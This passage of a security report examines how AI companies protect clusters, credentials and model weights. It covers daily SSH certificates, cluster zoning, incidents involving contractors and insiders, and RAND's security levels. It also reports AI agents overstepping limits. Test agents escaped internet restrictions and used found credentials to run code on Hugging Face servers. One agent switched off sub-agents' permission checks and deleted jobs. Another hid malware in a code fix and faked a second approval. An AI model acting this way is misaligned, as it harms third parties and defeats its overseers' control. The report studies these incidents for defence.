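4. When the user connects, the login machine checks NERSC's signature and the date. It doesn't need a stored copy of that user's key.
5. The next day, the user has to enter the password and a new code again.

Daily certificates largely solve the problem of blank passphrases. Administrators still can't tell whether a user has protected the key, but a stolen copy is useless after a day. Recovery is also easier. Edinburgh had to replace everyone's keys in 2020, while a centre with daily certificates can replace its own signing key and invalidate all the old certificates at once. The signing key becomes a very attractive target, because anyone who steals it can make a certificate for any user, so it should be kept well away from the machines that users log in to.

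To see how much expiry helps, suppose thieves steal 1,000 researchers' keys at a steady rate over a year and then try them all on the same day.

| | Permanent keys | 24-hour certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life of one stolen key | Until someone removes it, perhaps two years | 12 hours on average, 24 at most |
| Stolen per day | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Still working on the day of the attack | Up to 1,000 | 1 or 2 |

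The last figure is the daily number of thefts multiplied by the average remaining life of a certificate (2.7 × 0.5 days ≈ 1.4). The calculation assumes that thefts happen at random times of day and that every victim has a valid certificate at the time.

Expiry therefore works very well against thieves who collect keys or sell them. It is much less effective against a thief who is ready to act, since 12 hours is enough time to copy research code. A thief may also try to extend his access by adding a permanent key of his own, which is a good reason to refuse permanent keys, as NERSC does. He may leave a job running under the victim's name, so administrators should check the victim's jobs as well as cancel the login. Malware on the researcher's laptop can also copy each new certificate as it arrives.

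The certificate's security also depends on the sign-in before it. A caller who persuades a NERSC user to read out a password and code can then request a certificate. An AI company could prevent this by requiring a security key at step 1.

### Jobs that run without anyone present

Some programs need to connect to a cluster every night to deliver data or start jobs, when nobody is there to type a code. NERSC lets users apply for certificates that last longer than 24 hours, but someone has to authorise each one (NERSC, 2019). SSH certificates can also be restricted, for example to connecting from one address or running one command. A thief who stole a certificate that only allowed a server to deliver weather data could not use it to read anyone's files.

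If the official route is too awkward, users build their own. *sshproxy-rust Documentation* describes an unofficial tool that stores a user's NERSC password and the secret that generates the one-time codes, so it can renew certificates without the user typing the password or a code. Someone who breaks into the user's laptop could get both factors and make new certificates for as long as both factors remain valid, so the 24-hour limit on each certificate no longer protects the user much.

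Users of the US atmospheric research centre NCAR have a milder workaround. Their user group, NHUG, explains how to sign in once with two factors and send later sessions through the same connection. This doesn't require storing a password, but anyone who controls the laptop can use the connection while it stays open. Both examples suggest that a company should make its approved login method easy enough that engineers don't feel the need to replace it.

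### Separating the parts of a cluster

A thief who gets past the login machine shouldn't be able to reach everything behind it. Guo and colleagues divide a cluster into four zones. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft set of security rules, specifies who may enter each zone.

| Zone | What is there | Who may log in | What could go wrong |
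|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login machines, web portals and file-transfer machines | All authorised users | A thief watches other users' commands |
| Management | The job scheduler, system settings and logs | Administrators, by a path that ordinary users don't share | A thief acts in any user's name |
| Computing | The processors and GPUs that run the jobs | Administrators, and users on machines the scheduler has assigned to them | A thief finds data left in a GPU by the previous job |
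| Data storage | Shared files, including checkpoints | Administrators only; users reach their files from the other zones | A thief connects his own machine to the storage and reads everything |

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of these rules in May. The rules adapt 60 of NIST's standard security measures to supercomputers, and one of their stated purposes is to protect AI models. They are based on the expert judgement of people who run large systems at places such as Los Alamos and NASA, and include no figures on how often separation has stopped an intruder.

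The zones are also less separate than they appear in the table. According to the 2024 guide, root access on one computing machine may give root access to all of them, depending on the set-up. This makes the unexplained root access of 2020 especially worrying. Zones probably would not have stopped the 2020 intruders from moving between centres either, because the intruders used ordinary accounts on machines open to ordinary users. Bath's block on outgoing connections was aimed more directly at that problem. An AI company could make such a block permanent, since its researchers seldom need to log in from the cluster to another organisation's computers.

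Part of the draft fits AI companies poorly. It requires MFA at the entrance but lets users move between machines inside without a second check, as long as they keep the same identity. This makes sense for jobs that run on hundreds of machines, but a thief then has to pass only one check. The draft lets an organisation require MFA again for particular zones, and storage that holds model weights is an obvious place to do so.

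The draft also gives the computing and storage zones the lowest priority for logging, because the volume of records could slow the system down. That is reasonable for open science, but at an AI company the record of who read a checkpoint may be the only evidence of a theft. The company should therefore log access to checkpoints in detail, even if it records little about the rest of the storage.

### What a job can reach

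A job normally has all the rights of the person who submitted it. If a researcher can read forty projects' files, a thief can submit one small job in that researcher's name and read all forty. According to the 2024 guide, ordinary file permissions and the operating system are often the only barriers between users. The guide warns that containers, which package a program with the software it needs, can hide insecure software and give attackers more to exploit. A carefully configured container can also reduce risk, for example by limiting a faulty or malicious program to the folders it needs. But this stops a thief with a stolen login only if the cluster enforces the limit, because otherwise the thief can request more folders.

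**Secrets in notebooks and job scripts.** Researchers often need a password or API key inside a job, for example to download a dataset, and the quickest way to supply it is to type it into the script. A notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, can also store a key that someone printed once while testing. These files end up in shared folders, where colleagues copy them for their own work. Even a careful user may expose a key by including it in a command, because people on a shared login machine can see each other's commands and jobs, according to the 2024 guide. A thief with the least powerful account could therefore find credentials for much more powerful ones. Short-lived credentials for programs avoid this problem because the script no longer needs to contain a lasting password or key.

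Some software lets users send commands to a whole cluster through a network interface. The best-known example is Ray, an open-source program that AI teams use to spread work over many machines. Its designers expected it to run on a trusted network, and some operators left its control interface open without authentication. Anyone who can reach such an interface can run a job without stealing a password or deceiving an employee, so the sign-in defences described so far do not help.

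Guo and colleagues advise operators to isolate and secure these interfaces. Keeping them off the public internet is the most urgent step, but it doesn't stop a thief who connects from inside the cluster with an ordinary login. The interfaces should also require authentication and accept connections only from the machines that need them.

### Clusters rented from a cloud provider

Most of these practices work just as well on rented machines. A company can still require a security key at the login machine, issue daily certificates, block outgoing logins and keep secrets out of scripts.

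A traditional centre divides its zones using physically separate networks, while a cloud customer creates the boundaries in the provider's control panel. Anyone with an administrator's login to that panel can remove the boundaries, and may also be able to create a new machine and connect it to the storage (the danger in the last row of the table) without going through the cluster's login machine. Logins to the control panel therefore need at least as much protection as logins to the cluster. The company should also restrict who can attach storage or copy a disk.

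Other measures depend on the provider. The draft rules require operators to clear a GPU's memory before the next user gets it. On a rented cluster, the provider may have to do this, and the provider also controls the network used to manage the hardware. The customer can put these duties in the contract and ask for evidence that they are being met, or rent whole machines that no one else uses. Guo and colleagues suggest that clusters shared by several organisations may need a separate set of rules.

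Rented clusters do have an advantage with updates. Davenport thinks cloud services such as Amazon's handle them well, and Bath's newer system borrows their method of using two sets of control machines, so administrators can update one while the other keeps working. A company that rents its cluster can go further and replace each machine with a fresh, updated copy between jobs. This would also remove hidden files like those the intruder left in 2020, but not anything hidden in the shared storage.

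## Account and credential incidents at AI companies

An AI company can suffer a security incident without any outsider noticing, whereas users notice when a public supercomputer shuts down. Most of what the public knows about incidents at AI companies therefore comes from the companies themselves or from a few news reports. The cases below are only a selection. In most of them, someone used a contractor's access, an employee's own account or an exposed key.

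### Phishing emails to OpenAI staff

In 2024 a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter tried to get into OpenAI employees' computers. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent staff customer support emails. The attachments contained malware that could take screenshots and send data out. OpenAI says the attack failed. Its security team contacted the employees it thought were targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work mailboxes.

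OpenAI is the only source for this. The case is some evidence that email filters work, but not of what staff would have done if the emails had reached them. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover private mailboxes, which its filters don't protect.

### Outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg based its report on documents and one unnamed person, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

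The group could send requests to the model and read its answers. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the members, who met in a private Discord chat, guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they relied on the naming formats of earlier models, which they had learned from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI.

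Anthropic, which was still investigating at the time, said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The news reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's login worked for a model the contractor had no permission to use, provided they knew its address. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". A security key would not have prevented it, because the contractor was a genuine user. Anthropic or its vendor needed a list of which accounts could use which model, much like the separate list of projects and members at Isambard-AI.

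The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it, and asked for simple things such as websites. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is plausible, since if each of 2,000 people had a 0.1% chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one would is about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have broken in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this group had got in.

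Before Anthropic announced Mythos, Fortune learned of it from details in a publicly accessible database, which could be read without a stolen login.

### The breach at Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that the company used. According to Tom's Hardware, a group called TeamPCP compromised the tool, and a group called Lapsus$ then deliberately targeted Mercor and used the tool to get in. A gang active in 2022 was also called Lapsus$, but the shared name doesn't prove that the members are the same.

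The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including job applicants' profiles and personal information. Mercor also handles data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company after the breach.

Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*, a much weaker source, lists scans of passports and driving licences, facial data, internal Slack messages, API keys and SSH keys among the stolen material. If the list is accurate, the scans and facial data could remain useful to attackers long after the keys are replaced, because an impostor could use them to try to pass a help desk check that compares a caller's face with an official ID.

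But the Discord group apparently needed a naming pattern rather than any of those keys, and few companies would treat such a pattern as a secret. Changing every exposed password and key after the breach would not have stopped the group, because the pattern would have stayed the same. When a supplier loses data, its customers should therefore also ask what the thief has learned about their systems.

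### The labelling contractors' API key

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, includes a similar case from the same spring, involving a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers write and rate material for training AI models. The details here come from two summaries, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is.

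The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. It had no filters to block help with biological weapons.

The attackers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. Their access came through the vendor's environment, not the service that Anthropic's customers use.

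**What they didn't reach.** Anthropic says the contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and did not breach its core networks.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic. The company learned of the access from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The tip suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the contractors for weeks.

According to the report, about 50,000 people outside Anthropic had some access to its models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to a footnote, someone planning harm could probably have got a job at one of those vendors before April 2026. A gang that wanted to bribe or deceive a contractor would have had many people to target.

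### One event or two?

| | The Discord group | The labelling contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person and documents | Anthropic |
| People | A private group, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's credentials and a guessed location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Models | Mythos Preview, allegedly others | Mythos Preview and others |
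| Duration | From announcement day until at least Bloomberg's report | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| How Anthropic learned of it | Unclear | An outside tip |

The two accounts could easily describe the same event. Both involve contractors who reached the same model through a vendor's environment in the same month. The timing also fits, since the group got in during April and had had access for less than three weeks when Bloomberg published on the 21st. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, on a security vendor's website, claims that the Discord group used contractors' shared accounts and API keys. That would make the two accounts more alike, but a vendor's publicity is poor evidence for such a detail.

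There are also reasons to doubt it. The reports on the Discord group mention no flaw in a data collection platform, and the two summaries of Anthropic's report mention neither Mercor nor a guessed location. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, although Anthropic already knew of the allegation because it had given Bloomberg a statement. In the API-key case, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Both accounts could be true if Bloomberg asked for comment just before publishing, or if Anthropic needed a better tip to find the right vendor.

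Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the API key to the Discord group, so the two accounts may describe one event or two.

### Employees with legitimate access

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a court filing also says he used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives would probably meet Saudi ministers. He often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia.

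He allegedly targeted private conversations and travel plans, using his own staff account. The reported allegations don't include copying code or weights. They are also only allegations, whereas Linwei Ding was convicted of trade-secret theft.

An internal AI search tool could make any staff account more useful to a thief, who could ask a question and get the relevant documents without knowing which files to look for, as Ding had to. The tool may also help investigators if it records the questions, because they reveal more about a person's intentions than a list of opened files does.

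Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had warned for years about how widely information was available inside the company. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) adds that much of the code was in one shared repository and that some research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights.

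Both statements could be true, in which case a caller who persuaded an ordinary engineer to hand over a login could have learned a lot about how OpenAI builds its models without gaining access to a finished one.

OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers is harder to classify. Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential data with an outside AI safety organisation. In The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, one researcher says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in for an investigation, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Another says he removed sensitive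 details before sharing anything. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

OpenAI hasn't said what the information was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The disagreement is about what authorised staff may pass on, which sign-in checks can't settle. Nobody alleges that the researchers stole a login.

### AI agents that found credentials

METR was investigating an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in July 2026. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents got past the limits meant to keep them off the internet. They then exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, recovered exposed credentials and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator access to one server and obtained a limited amount of private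 data.

The agents don't appear to have deceived any employee. They used credentials that someone had left where the agents could find them, the same weakness as storing passwords in notebooks and job scripts on a shared cluster. In June another OpenAI agent had taken credentials and internal files from an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. Software can quickly search thousands of files for a forgotten key, a tedious job for a person, so careless storage of secrets is probably more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

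Anthropic's report describes an accident inside a cluster, and ai.rud.is recounts it in detail. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on the cluster, which had very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring didn't cover that employee's use of AI or the additional agents.

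This was not a theft, and Anthropic says its current controls would very probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. But staff discovered the agents only because jobs disappeared. A thief with the same employee's login might have been able to start similar agents to copy files, which would not have made any jobs disappear.

Agents can also attempt deception themselves. In late July the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs the agents acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious run, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malware hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

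That was an attempt during a test, and the agent had picked the wrong project. It is still a warning about two-person approval, because two accounts may not belong to two different people. AI companies and their suppliers also depend on open-source tools, as Mercor's use of LiteLLM shows.

### Using a model, reading internal information, taking the weights

News reports often use the same words for very different losses. Users could reportedly only use Mythos on someone else's computers, but Fortune's headline said that they had "leaked" it, which could suggest that they had a copy.

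Until the company cancels a stolen key or login, the thief can ask the model for harmful help, particularly if the filters are off. Because the company runs the model, though, it may have a record of the requests. Anthropic, for example, was able to review the contractors' logs.

The thief can keep the model's answers, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) worries most that the contractors could have used the API key for distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the model trained on them. Over two weeks, that would take about 700 transcripts a day, which a program with an API key could easily collect. There is no evidence that the contractors did this.

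Criminals also steal keys from an AI company's customers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's systems or staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful enough.

A company can't revoke stolen **internal information** the way it can revoke a stolen credential. A document about training methods stays valuable until the methods are out of date. Other information is mainly useful for the next attack, such as the naming pattern that reportedly let someone use an ordinary contractor's login to access Mythos.

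**The weights** are the worst thing to lose, because someone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, where the company can't log or filter its use or revoke access. Using a model doesn't normally bring a thief much closer to getting the weights, since they stay on the server. Stealing them requires access to the storage or to the machines that run the model. None of the incidents above is known to have given an attacker that access.

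### Why the lack of a public case proves little

None of these cases shows anyone using phone deception or a SIM swap to get into a training cluster or steal model weights. They are only a selection, so there may be a public case that does. Even if a complete search found none, that would be weak evidence that no such attack had ever happened.

One reason is that companies don't always notice what goes on in their own systems. Anthropic needed a tip to find the contractors. Its models also broke into real websites three times during an evaluation in which they weren't supposed to have internet access, and according to thezvi, the company found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. For eleven months, a setting that switched off the biological filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic concluded there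 was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The website break-ins and the faulty setting went unnoticed at first even though nobody was trying to hide them, and a competent thief would try to hide a theft.

A company that discovers a theft of model weights may not disclose it, since laws on personal data don't cover weights. It may also delay disclosure. The Australian government complained that it learned of the intrusion into its Medicare site only months later.

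How much we can infer from a lack of reported thefts depends almost entirely on how often companies detect and disclose them, which nobody outside the companies knows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we put the chance that someone has stolen weights by deceiving staff at 30%. If such a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, and a thorough search found no report, our estimate should fall to about 26%. If the chance of it becoming public were 90%, our estimate should fall to about 4%.

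## Expert judgement: which attackers each set of defences should stop

An AI company can't determine from the public cases how much defence is enough, so it has to rely partly on the judgement of people who protect or attack such systems for a living. RAND has collected their opinions twice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better.

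Both reports describe the defences a company would probably need if it wanted to stop a certain kind of attacker, but they don't cover which attackers a company ought to be able to stop.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
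| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, and skilled gangs on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

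Insiders have far less money than the other attackers in OC3, but they start with access. RAND puts them in this category because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a major gang.

The scale rates operations rather than groups, so one gang can appear in two rows. UNC6671 targeted dozens of companies by phone in early 2026. Its operation against a typical target might rate OC2, while one that spent months on a single AI company might rate OC3. The public record of its calls may therefore understate what it could do to a higher-priority target.

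The 2024 report mentions a phishing service that gets past multi-factor authentication for $400 a month, which even an OC1 attacker could afford. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for insiders at phone companies. One week at the top rate would cost twice an OC2 attacker's entire budget, but an OC3 attacker could pay it for almost a year. Some insiders would presumably accept much less.

### How opinions became security levels

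For the 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights. Attackers had already used most of them against real systems. Experts helped RAND score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to get the attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic defences. A high score for social engineering therefore doesn't mean it would work as well against a company that uses security keys.

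RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack that defence blocks. It then adjusted the levels in further discussions with the experts.

According to RAND, even amateurs can send phishing messages on an enormous scale, and slightly more advanced attacks defeat the most common kinds of multi-factor authentication. The experts differed relatively little about such digital attacks, but widely about human intelligence, the category that includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. They generally agreed, though, that insiders were a significant risk.

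The 2026 report centres on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing, and the researchers also conducted eight interviews. The list of attacks grew to 44, including six specific to insights, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets of scores to see where a security level was too weak or too strong.

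A score made this way partly measures how much the experts agree. If all twenty thought an attack was just about feasible, it would presumably score 5. If ten thought it easy and ten thought it impossible, it would score about 3, even though half the experts considered it more feasible than anyone did in the first case. Elsewhere the report describes the experts as rating feasibility directly from 1 to 5, which would avoid this problem, so it is unclear how to read the scores.

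### What worried the 2026 panel

The panel judged several attack routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including social engineering, exposed credentials, faulty configurations and former employees. They rely mainly on mistakes by people and organisations, so the attacker doesn't need much technical skill.

Human intelligence was the panel's greatest concern. The report includes bribery, extortion and seduction in this category, but the workshop participants stressed the more ordinary problem of employees giving away sensitive information in conversations or conference talks. Adversaries can encourage this through elicitation, a spying technique in which they steer an apparently innocent conversation towards what they want to know.

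A phone phisher who wants the weights needs a working login, and a security key can stop him from getting one. But if he wants a training method, he could pose as a fellow researcher and ask about it. None of the sign-in defences apply then, because he never signs in to anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers value openness and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

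AI tools create another way around access controls. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal restricted code to someone who isn't allowed to open the files. An attacker who steals an ordinary engineer's login could then use the assistant to get code that the engineer can't open. Giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it prevents this. The report's stricter levels also ban assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

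### Identity and personnel measures, level by level

The five security levels match the five attacker capacities, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their versions insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), and a company may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. The table covers only measures that concern identity, access and staff.

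| Level | For the weights (2024) | Added for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-factor authentication, single sign-on, no more access than a job needs, basic training | Almost nothing new of this kind |
| 2 | Security keys for sensitive access to weights, regular training and drills | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Approval by several people, fewer people with access, an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments, temporary administrator rights, checks on new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
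| 4 | A stronger insider programme, occasional integrity tests of staff | Two-person access, biometric checks, compulsory holidays, reporting of relationships, travel rules |
| 5 | Supervision of everyone with physical access, no way to recover lost keys | Security clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site |

**Level 1 (SL1)** should stop amateurs but looks too weak against phone calls and relay attacks. It accepts any kind of multi-factor authentication, including kinds that the $400 phishing service can get past. RAND acknowledges that SL1 stops only "the most trivial attackers". Security keys first appear at SL2, where the summary gives them as an example of how to protect sensitive access to weights. A company could meet that description and still accept text codes for email and chat, which would leave its research discussions exposed.

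**Insiders** enter the threat model at SL3. The 2024 report says SL2 doesn't cover them, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is also the level most relevant to stolen logins, because a caller who takes over a researcher's account gains that researcher's access to the cluster. RAND also makes this connection. Letting fewer people reach the weights, and limiting how they can copy them, works against both a dishonest employee and an outsider posing as an honest one.

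The 2026 report calls for dividing insights into compartments so that few people know everything. The division is informal at ISL2, while at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The wide access to code that OpenAI staff described to Reuters might fall short even of ISL2, except for the sensitive projects that the company says it keeps separate.

Compartments make stolen logins less useful, but they slow research. At ISL5, the rules would also affect private life through travel limits and on-site housing.

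The summary tables in both reports don't mention identity checks before a help desk resets a password or enrols a new second factor. This is surprising, because a caller who gets a new key from the help desk doesn't need to defeat the old one. SL5 does avoid this problem for keys to the weights by barring any alternative way of retrieving them. Most companies couldn't work that way, because one lost key might lock them out of their own model permanently. A company that uses the levels as a checklist should therefore add the help-desk checks itself, preferably at SL2.

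RAND's benchmarks borrow from US government rules, though RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". SL3 includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, a standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and later those in the Defense Department's strictest certification for suppliers. SL4 adds the highest tier of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most secret intelligence. These standards were written for government information, so they don't require an AI company that holds none to protect its weights this way.

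### How many people, and how much data

The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but argued much more about the higher levels, especially over measures that would slow research.

Experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unrealistic or not worth the drawbacks.

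An example with invented numbers shows why the first group worries. If each authorised person has a 0.1% chance per year of being bribed or deceived into helping a thief, the chance that at least one of 30 people helps is about 3% a year. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 63%.

As a compromise, RAND suggests letting people use the weights through a restricted interface that makes copying difficult. If that interface blocked 19 out of 20 thefts, the risk with 1,000 people would fall to about 5%, not far above the risk with 30 people and no interface. The dispute is therefore partly about how well the interface would work. But a single flaw in it could help a thief who had taken over any of the 1,000 accounts, so it would be sensible to limit the number of people as well.

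The other dispute concerned outbound limits, which cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some experts called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would do severe harm. RAND included limits enforced by hardware, but only from SL4. Even if outbound limits protect weights, they can do little to protect insights, because a few lines of code can get out under almost any cap.

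The 2026 panel disagreed about physical security, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that it was necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered it essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks others haven't seen, or they may overestimate how often such attacks happen outside their own field. Either way, a panel with more intelligence specialists would probably have produced a stricter ISL4.

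For the most part, people who wanted strict security admitted that it would significantly reduce productivity, and those who objected to that loss didn't deny the threat. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the lost productivity, which is a question for a company's leaders more than its security staff.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND's definitions are more cautious at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal gangs and insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

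Some experts went further and claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. At the other extreme, some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker. SL5 is better understood as a research goal than as a tested design, because experts disagree so widely.

SL5 is difficult to achieve mainly because companies want to sell access to their models. It would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. For those copies, RAND recommended developing hardware that would hold the weights and allow only certain operations on them. SL5 would also require eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

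If each layer stopped nine attackers in ten, independently of the others, one in 100 would get through two layers and one in 100 million would get through eight. But the layers are not independent if one administrator's login can change the settings of five of them. An attacker who steals that login faces far fewer than eight obstacles. The people who administer the identity provider therefore need at least as much protection as the people who handle the weights.

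The field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues, published the same month as the report on insights, suggests much of this work is unfinished. The people they consulted ranked confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, fourth in importance. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, similar to the device RAND wanted in 2024, eighth. Thiergart's task force is working on the same problem.

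The agenda's first priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. That is a policy for governments, and ranking it first suggests that the group doubted whether companies could solve the problem with better security. Staff vetting is in the agenda but not among its top ten priorities, even though RAND's 2026 panel worried most about people. However, the two groups were answering different questions. A company can already do a lot about its own staff, while the agenda looks for areas where the whole field needs to make progress.

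Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL4 or ISL5 to start early on the slowest parts, such as secure buildings and staff vetting. This seems right even for a company that doubts it will ever need either level, provided the early steps are cheap. A company can switch on a new sign-in rule in a week, but ISL5's isolated buildings can take years.

### How far to trust the ratings

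The best argument for asking experts is that the public record leaves out much of what they know. Many of the national security specialists interviewed in 2024 said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a rating based only on published cases would miss them. When there was evidence that someone had already carried out an attack, RAND overruled experts who called it infeasible.

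But the individual scores rest on few opinions. In 2024 most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the 2026 panel was even smaller. After the first round in 2024, RAND showed the experts draft scores and encouraged them to concentrate on those they thought were wrong. This saves time, but people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, and an expert who doesn't comment on a score may seem to agree with it.

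The experts also have their own interests. Of the 32 interviewed in 2024, 14 worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Security staff may favour measures that would justify a bigger budget, and their colleagues may resist measures that would slow them down. These biases could partly offset each other, but nobody can tell by how much.

The three documents are also not independent of one another. Sella Nevo is an author of all three. Dan Lahav, an author of the 2024 report and the agenda, co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and both documents recommend such testing. The agenda discloses this and had independent reviewers, but agreement between the three documents is still weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

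Neither report has data on outcomes. Nobody has shown that companies at SL3 suffer fewer thefts than companies at SL2, and this would be hard to show while companies keep their security levels and losses secret.

A few of the recommendations can be checked against other evidence. That evidence supports security keys, which stopped the attacker at Cloudflare for reasons given in the protocol analysis. The levels require training from the start, and SL2 adds drills to find and educate staff who break the rules, but training made little difference in the San Diego trial. Experts seem more reliable about which attacks are possible than about how much a familiar remedy helps.

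The experts agreed more readily on which measures belong at each level than on which ones matter most. This makes the levels less useful to a company that can afford only half of the measures this year.

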